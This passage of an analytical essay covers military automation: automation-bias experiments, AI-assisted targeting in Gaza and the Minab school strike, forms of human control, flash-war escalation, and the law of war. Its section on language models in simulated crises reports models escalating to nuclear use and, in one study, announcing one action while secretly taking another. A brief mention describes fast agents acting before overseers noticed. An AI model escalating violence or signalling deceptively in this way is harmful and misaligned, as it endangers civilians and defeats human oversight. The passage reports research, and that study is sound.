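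Hawley thinks better training would help only up to a point. People are bad at watching a machine for hours when nothing happens, and they lose the detailed picture of the situation they need to step in. When something does go wrong, they notice it later and take longer to regain control than people who have been operating the system by hand. In the formula, automation raises the attack rate and lengthens the time to notice. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

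*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Patriot shootings to support a theory that military accidents stem partly from how armed forces buy equipment and develop software, rather than only from crew mistakes. In a similar dispute, the Navy first blamed the crew after the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley's description of Patriot also supports Ding's theory. The designers gave operators few points at which they could influence a single engagement in automatic mode, and training can't add more.

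After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot didn't fire again in that war. This kept friendly aircraft safe, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire, and the soldiers were lucky that no more missiles came.

Later changes were more moderate. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, increased oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley still wasn't satisfied in 2017. Training was hardly longer than before, operators moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar mistakes still happened in tests whenever events departed from the script.

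Neither shooting proves that having an officer approve each shot would have been safer. An officer asked to approve the attack on the Tornado would have seen the same false classification and had little time to question it. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against these aircraft. That is a terrible proportion, but the sample is too small to predict how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war.

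Hawley also thinks that a crew can supervise too closely. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, people who insist on checking each interception may let some through. He supports heavy automation in that case, provided the crew have learned from experience when to trust it.

### Experiments on automation bias

The two Patriot accidents suggest that trained people can trust a machine too much, but they can't show how common the problem is. Experiments can measure it, at least in simple tasks. Researchers distinguish automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. The *Vincennes* crew showed algorithm aversion when they rejected correct Aegis data. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, found that automation bias helps explain incidents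 involving Tesla cars, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence.

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults across the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. The samples from China and Russia covered only urban adults. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

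They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten scored rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants in a ninth condition received no advice.

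People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. With more knowledge, the bias levelled off. This pattern resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. An army that gives its officers a one-hour introduction to AI might therefore make them more likely to trust it too much.

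In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets, of whom 236 took part, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves.

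| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it wasn't (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a person or an AI mattered little. This is how a sensible officer should behave, and it is encouraging evidence that education or selection can reduce automation bias. The study doesn't show whether education or selection was responsible, because the cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds, although the estimated chances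 in the table account for AI knowledge and practice scores.

The figures for rejected advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That would produce about 520 cases, counting both agreement and disagreement, which is almost exactly the number in the table. The total therefore probably includes cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If the AI confirms a correct answer and the cadet keeps it, the cadet hasn't rejected any advice, so the true rate of rejection may be much lower. For the same reason, cadets may have abandoned a correct answer more than 8.3% of the time when the AI contradicted it.

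Even the cadets' rate of 8.3% matters when there are many targets. If software sends an officer 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, he would approve about four of those 50 at the cadets' rate and nine at the public's. The cadets had to form their own opinion before they saw the advice. An officer in a busy headquarters may see the recommendation first, so he could approve more of the wrong ones.

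Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases. An officer who has approved 900 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one. He may still approve fewer wrong attacks than he would with a worse program, but his approval adds less protection than it seems to.

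The experiment also leaves out the boredom that worried Vane, since it took the cadets about 12 minutes and they knew that every picture required an answer. It could not test whether people fail to act because the machine gives no warning, a form of automation bias that became important in Iran in 2026.

### Approval at high volume

When software proposes many targets, the time available to check each one depends on the number of reviewers:

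time per target = number of reviewers × working time ÷ number of targets.

One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day has 36 seconds for each. Twenty officers working eight hours a day for three days would have almost half an hour for each. A headquarters can therefore keep up with very fast software if it employs enough people, but one reason to buy the software is to save staff.

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations from six unnamed intelligence officers that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The six also said that early in the war, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that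 the person was male.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Citing a December 2024 investigation by *The Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that reviews lasted seconds is probably wrong. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before an attack. They address the controversy only in a footnote. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of how long each review took.

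Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which a small team could finish in a week. At ten minutes each, the same list would take almost 6,200 hours, or about three years of work for one person. If review really took 20 seconds, an officer could confirm a name and a voice but couldn't reconsider the evidence for putting the name on the list.

If commanders' standards were the main cause, longer reviews might not have changed much. The person who sets the required confidence level may have the most influence over who dies. If the software's estimates are accurate, lowering that level from 90% to 80% could raise the share of wrong names on the list from at most 10% to as much as 20% before any reviewer starts work.

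### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to prepare targets on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data to help officers find targets and plan attacks. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

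American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared the targets beforehand, so this average doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each attack. Preparing such target lists took hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

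Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of those 2,000 checked whether targets were correct, though many probably never did, and without them the army has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

It is unclear how much of the target selection AI did. Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude, and earlier reports held that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently didn't play a decisive part in choosing targets. "Suggested" could mean anything from finding a new target to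 sorting a list that analysts had already made, and the difference matters for judging who made a mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Klare puts the toll at over 170, most of them students. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026) reports that more than 100 children were killed.

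The Pentagon's investigation began in March and was nearly complete months later, according to officials who took part. But the Pentagon had still not released its report in October, and senior officials wanted to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's investigation and several other outlets repeated it, so their articles aren't independent confirmation.

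The best-supported finding is that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

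Staff should have caught the error when they rechecked the target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* says intelligence officers are supposed to compare old target data with newer satellite imagery. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that they instead relied on imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school. This is puzzling because commercial images had shown signs of a school by 2018.

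The officials also blamed decisions made by people not directly involved in targeting. The government demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had only one person left on its team of ten. No one from these teams reviewed the school, and nobody knows whether a review would have saved it.

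The evidence about AI's role is weaker. Staff entered the site into Maven with its false military label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed the people who had supplied the stale data.

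These accounts can all be true. The false label came from a database that people maintained, and nothing published so far shows that AI mistook the school for a base. AI may still have contributed indirectly if officers checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. Failing to act because a machine gives no warning would be a form of automation bias, the one that the West Point experiment couldn't measure. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some.

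Minab also doesn't show that events moved too fast for people to think. The evidence had been available for years, and an officer with a recent photograph might have recognised a playground in seconds. There was probably some time even after launch, since a Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner and can take an hour to reach a distant target. But a veto was useless because nobody involved in the launch knew of a reason to use it.

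### What each form of control can prevent

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Armed forces have two other options. A person can watch a weapon that attacks by itself and veto its attacks in real time, or a commander can limit in advance what it may attack, where, when and how often.

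| Form of control | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Any mistake that the officer recognises before approving | Errors in the data he relies on, and errors he misses because there are too many targets |
| Live veto | Later attacks in a series, and attacks that the crew can still call off | Attacks that hit before the stop takes effect, and mistakes that nobody notices |
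| Limits set beforehand | Attacks outside the permitted place, time, type of target or number | Mistakes within the limits, and harm from changes that the commander did not foresee |

Approval is the only one of the three that makes a person consider every target. Its value depends on what that person knows and how much time they have. In Minab, people approved the attack that killed the children. But approval at least gives a person the chance to use information the machine lacks, such as a phone call from an aid worker saying that families have moved into a building.

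Giving a person a live veto slows a system only slightly, but the veto fails when the harm happens quickly or out of sight. The same problem exists outside the armed forces. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a case in which a developer learned only afterwards what its fast-acting software agents had done.

Limits set beforehand work even if the supervisor does nothing. The weapon that attacks every two seconds would make ten attacks before a supervisor who needs 20 seconds could stop it, but with a limit of four it would make only four. A commander could also let it continue in batches of four, with an officer authorising each new batch. If each authorisation takes ten seconds, the weapon makes four attacks every 18 seconds, or about 13 a minute instead of 30. That slower rate may be acceptable for attacking parked vehicles, but it could be fatal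 for a ship defending itself against 12 missiles.

Limits on time and place reduce the chance that a weapon will encounter something unexpected. Suppose a civilian vehicle crosses a stretch of desert once an hour on average. A weapon that searches there for ten minutes will encounter an average of one vehicle every six missions, while one that searches for six hours will encounter an average of six per mission. The software is equally accurate, but the longer mission gives it 36 times as many opportunities to kill a civilian.

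Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that such limits are real control, and they have a good case. An artillery officer can't recall a shell, but few people would say he has no control over where it lands. An Aegis captain approves the rules for automatic fire months in advance, and that decision may be more careful than one made by an exhausted watch officer with ten seconds left. The earlier decision also leaves a clear record of who set the rules, though the law may or may not hold that person responsible.

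The comparison with artillery is imperfect, though, because the officer chooses where the shell will land, while the commander of a searching weapon chooses only the area in which the machine will look for a target. Limits set before launch can't account for a school bus that enters the area afterwards or an enemy who surrenders. Control by limits is therefore strongest where the surroundings are simple and change slowly, as in the deep ocean, and weakest in a town.

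Some limits are also more dependable than others. A limit on time or on the number of shots needs only a timer or a counter, and a boundary on a map needs only reliable navigation. A limit on target type depends on the machine's ability to recognise the target, which may be what has failed. A rule that allowed Patriot to fire only at missiles would not have protected the Tornado, because Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile. A limit of one shot would not have saved the Tornado, but it would have kept the same mistake from killing the crew of the next aircraft.

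## Could combat at machine speed start or widen a war by accident?

Two automated forces could begin fighting without anyone deciding that they should. Even if both follow reasonable rules, each may answer the other's last move within a second or two, and shooting could start before either government knows there is a problem. In a larger version, called a flash war, fighting spreads faster than leaders can stop it. No flash war has happened, so analysts have to judge the danger from hypothetical cases, war games and a stock-market crash.

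Strategists distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody meant to do, as when a software fault launches a missile. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts on purpose without realising how threatening the act will look to the other. A flash war would probably combine the two.

### A drifting boat

Suppose two countries, Red and Blue, claim the same shoal, and each keeps ten armed, uncrewed boats there. Both have programmed their boats with the same four rules:

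1. If a foreign boat comes within two kilometres, track it with targeting radar.
2. If a foreign boat's targeting radar locks on, jam it.
3. If a foreign boat starts jamming at close range, treat this as the start of an attack and fire one missile at it.
4. If a missile hits any boat in the force, every other boat fires at the nearest foreign boat.

Suppose Blue and Red boats carry missiles and follow firing rules, each of which a lawyer could defend as self-defence. A Blue boat's engine fails, and the current carries it towards a Red boat. The other boats are about five kilometres from their targets, so their missiles, flying at 300 metres a second, would arrive in about 17 seconds.

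| Time | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The Blue boat drifts inside two kilometres | None |
| 1 s | The Red boat tracks it with targeting radar | 1 |
| 2 s | The Blue boat jams the radar | 2 |
| 3 s | The Red boat fires | 3 |
| 10 s | The missile hits the Blue boat | None |
| 11 s | Blue's other nine boats fire | 4 |
| 28 s | Their missiles arrive | None |
| 29 s | The surviving Red boats fire back | 4 |

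If supervisors on both sides need 20 seconds after the first shot to notice it, decide what to do and stop their boats, their orders take effect at 23 seconds, by which time nine Blue missiles are in the air. Afterwards each government can use accurate records to blame the other. Blue can show that a Red missile destroyed a boat with a dead engine, and Red can show that an intruder crossed the line and jammed its radar.

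Whether a clash grows depends on the rules each side follows when responding, but greater speed leaves people less time to change those rules. Suppose each response is *g* times as forceful as the action that provoked it. After *n* responses, the force is *g*ⁿ times its original level. If *g* is 1.2 and human captains respond once an hour, the clash is about six times as intense after ten hours, and ministers have had that time to telephone each other. Machines that respond every two seconds make 30 responses in a minute, by which time the clash is about 237 times as intense. If *g* is 0.8, the same 30 responses reduce the clash to about a thousandth of its original level.

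Blue could therefore have prevented this fight by itself. If its second rule had required the boat to report the radar instead of jamming it, the exchange would have ended after one second. But a rival who knows Blue's boats never respond can push them off the shoal.

The danger doesn't depend on fully autonomous weapons either. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of a flash war between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange. The historians in their story are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but people who act quickly on automated warnings could complete the same kind of chain of events as the boats.

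### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre compared the danger to a stock-market "flash crash" in Foreign Policy (2018). On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Nearly $1 trillion in market value disappeared in minutes, according to the blog essay Lewis, in *Flash War*, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for a cent. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that September:

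- At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Their price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.
- By 2:41 fast-trading programs that had bought many of the contracts were selling them again. In the next four and a half minutes the price fell by more than 5%.
- At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to rise.
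- By about 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

The selling program was designed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, so that it would not swamp the market. But fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Researchers still dispute how much the original order contributed to the crash, but the feedback resembles that between the boats.

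A trading halt works because buyers and sellers depend on an exchange to match their orders. When the exchange stops, everyone stops at once, so nobody loses by being first to hold back. People can then check their programs and decide what a share is worth. After 2010, regulators added more halts. Trading in a single share now normally pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%.

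In a war, no one can halt both sides at once the way an exchange can halt trading. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off both sides' missiles. If Blue stops its boats for five minutes and Red doesn't, Blue may lose them all. And no one can cancel the results afterwards, the way the exchanges cancelled the trades.

Physical combat is unlikely to erupt faster than the crash did, although the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a flash war could, because battlefields lack the tight regulation of markets. A trader can resell the same contract thousands of times, but a boat can fire each missile only once. Twenty boats with four missiles each could launch at most 80 before reloading.

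Forces also take time to travel. A sell order arrives in a fraction of a second, while a cruise missile needs about 17 minutes to fly 300 kilometres, and a fleet 2,000 kilometres away, sailing at 55 kilometres an hour, needs a day and a half to arrive. Leaders can use that time to withhold permission. The clash at the shoal spreads to air bases and cities only if someone orders attacks on them or has already written rules that connect them to the clash.

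The comparison with markets is therefore closest in cyber operations, electronic warfare and short-range fights between forces already in place. Elsewhere, a war would more plausibly start with a minute-long clash, followed by days of human decisions by angry leaders who don't know how the clash began. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, the use of threats to discourage an attack.

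### A war game with autonomous forces

RAND tested the idea with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future crisis in East Asia. All of them had many autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give each one.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, published a turn-by-turn account of a wargame in which China announced that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, partly to show resolve, but China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the move, and the blockade failed.

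In the game, China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at both fleets. The fleets suffered casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

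RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account suggests other causes as well. The Americans didn't understand a blockade that a machine had designed, and China attacked uncrewed craft because this seemed to carry little risk. Neither mistake required anyone to act within seconds. One game can't show how often such a crisis would end this way, since other players might have ignored the lost cargo ship.

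### When the losses are machines

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue instead that uncrewed systems are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk, according to The Forge, an Australian military website. A government that loses a drone but no soldiers has less reason to seek revenge.

Three recent cases fit this view. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force. By contrast, after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria within a week. These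 cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it, because they differed in many other ways.

RAND's analysis rated the risk of escalation lowest when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and highest when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. Replacing a ship's crew with software could therefore make a crisis safer, but replacing the officer who decides when the ship fires could make it more dangerous.

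The game also exposed the weakness in the supporters' case. If destroying a machine seems like a minor act, more people will try it, and the next target may have a crew. RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better because attacking them is a more serious step. The safer arrangement had another drawback, because it left Japan and the United States reacting to Chinese moves.

### Language models in simulated crises

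Researchers have also tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model played eight countries for 14 one-day turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

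All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps. Even in the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and it used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but an early version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues offered the study only as a proof of concept.

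Comparing AI models with people gives more mixed results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play a war game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the game, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Three GPT models then played the same game separately, imitating teams of experts.

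Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The experts' choices did not measurably change when they learned that the weapon was inaccurate or its crew poorly trained.

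*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most dramatic results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

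One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

Payne also simulated accidents. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive, though already extreme, action that an accident then escalated. Better judgement by the opponent would not have solved this problem, because the opponent could not tell an accident from a decision.

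It is unclear how much of this aggression comes from the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the goal's role as a hypothesis. But a real government would also give its software goals, so the finding is as much a warning about instructions as a criticism of Payne's design.

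The largest test so far is Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Eight models answered about 380,000 multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. When asked about escalation, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers were threats, and no model chose to use the weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers. When a model was asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. An officer who asked only once could easily fail to realize that the software might answer differently if asked again.

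Even the language of the question can affect a model's recommendation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models decide the last round of a conflict in which only their side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The study framed the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike.

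None of these studies tested a deployed weapon. The software that aims a ship's gun at a missile tracks a moving object without assessing national credibility. The games did not test machine speed either, since a turn usually represents hours or days. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), for example, people faced an AI-powered adversary in an Arctic crisis, and five turns covered about 24 hours.

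The results are more relevant to software that advises staff and leaders, where an aggressive option at the top of a list could influence a tired official. Researchers would learn more by testing officials and the software together. In *Play to Prevent*, Rautenbach recommends war games for studying teams of people and software in nuclear command, because players must act on partial information over several turns.

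### Petrov and nuclear warning

In the best-known case of a person correcting a machine's mistake, a Soviet warning system signalled to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, writes that the rules required Petrov to report an attack to his superiors, and that this would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Petrov instead reported that the alarm was false. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engine flames.

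Petrov later explained that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. His first reason shows that a person can add knowledge missing from the satellite data, in this case an understanding of why countries start wars. Johnson argues that replacing human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions would be destabilising.

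Petrov's report may not have been all that prevented a war, since his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Another officer in his place might have followed the rules, and the crew of the *Vincennes* showed that people can misread correct information from a machine. Petrov also had minutes to think, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. His case is a good argument for keeping people in nuclear decisions, where there is some time, but it does not apply to a sailor who has six seconds to decide.

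AI could give people like Petrov more time. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence in space by helping leaders assess threats faster and more accurately. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need ten to compare satellite and radar data, software that did this in one minute would give leaders 29 minutes to decide instead of 20. A system that had learned to recognise sunlight on clouds might have prevented Petrov's false alarm. The benefit depends on leaders using the extra minutes to think, and on the software correctly interpreting unusual events, even when it has no past examples to learn from.

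In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues still listed both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states that have made some such commitment, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea were not on the list.

The American-Chinese statement is a political promise without inspections, and it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep it while relying on software that wrongly reports an attack, or that ranks a nuclear strike as the best of three options. It does not apply to uncrewed boats with conventional missiles, although a clash between them could begin the crisis in which a president has to make that decision.

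### How would such a war end?

Scharre had already raised his worry about ending such a war in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). CNAS (2021), the think tank that published Kania's report, shares that worry.

A physical flash war might end on its own, since the boats at the shoal would run out of missiles within minutes. Leaders could use the pause to talk, but they could also use it to send more boats. If they agreed to stop, every weapon would have to receive the order and obey it. Suppose 2,000 drones are in the field and jamming keeps the order from 5% of them. Those 100 drones would keep attacking, and the enemy's drones would shoot back if they still followed a rule like the boats' fourth one.

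Human forces can also be hard to call back. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their governments signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. Some autonomous weapons would be almost as hard to reach. Another RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that might cross the ocean at 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres, and communicating with it under water would be difficult. A person could decide to launch it and then be unable to call it back after a ceasefire.

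Before a war, armed forces could program drones to stop attacking after an hour unless they receive a new order, so that a drone that lost its radio link would not keep fighting. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the new orders, so the rule suits attack drones better than a ship's last defences. Rivals could also agree in advance on a ceasefire signal, a channel that neither side would jam, and separate areas to which their machines would withdraw. The ceasefire signal would have to be simple, because RAND expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. If a single attack occurred after a ceasefire, commanders should call each other before anyone fires back.

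The war might also continue at a low level. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) links military automation to "chronic limited conflicts" and to suffering that outsiders fail to notice. If Red and Blue lose only boats, neither government faces much pressure at home to escalate or to make peace. They could replace the boats every month and keep fighting over the shoal for years.

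## Is it unlawful or wrong to leave decisions to kill to machines?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. The general law of war determines whether an armed force may use one, just as it does for a rifle. Automatic fire at an incoming missile is fairly easy to justify under that law. Justification is harder when a commander activates a weapon without knowing exactly what or whom it will hit. Even a lawful killing can be morally wrong. Banning these weapons could also be wrong if they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

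### Three duties in the law of war

Distinction means armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or their property. It also protects enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target, choosing a weapon that limits the harm, warning civilians if circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

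A soldier with a rifle usually makes these judgements about one target, just before he fires. The user of an autonomous weapon can't, because he doesn't know exactly when and where it will strike, or which object will trigger the strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that he must instead judge in advance every strike the weapon could make while it is active, anywhere in its area of operation, allowing for any change he could reasonably foresee.

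The ICRC promotes the law of war but can't make it, and some lawyers reject its premise that a person has to make these judgements. They argue that the rules on precautions require a certain analysis, and that a machine could satisfy the rules by doing it well. The treaty's wording is a difficulty for this argument, though not a decisive one, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. But a commander who tests a machine thoroughly and then relies on it has arguably planned the attack himself.

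Governments have settled on something vaguer. According to SIPRI (2023), they seem to agree that people may use machines to inform and carry out these judgements, but not without limit. Participants in SIPRI's workshop gave four reasons for a limit:

- Some of the rules are addressed to people.
- Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Some judgements depend on context that engineers can't turn into technical indicators.
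- Unlimited reliance would breach the Martens Clause, an old provision that keeps the principles of humanity and the public conscience in force.

### Half an hour over an industrial estate

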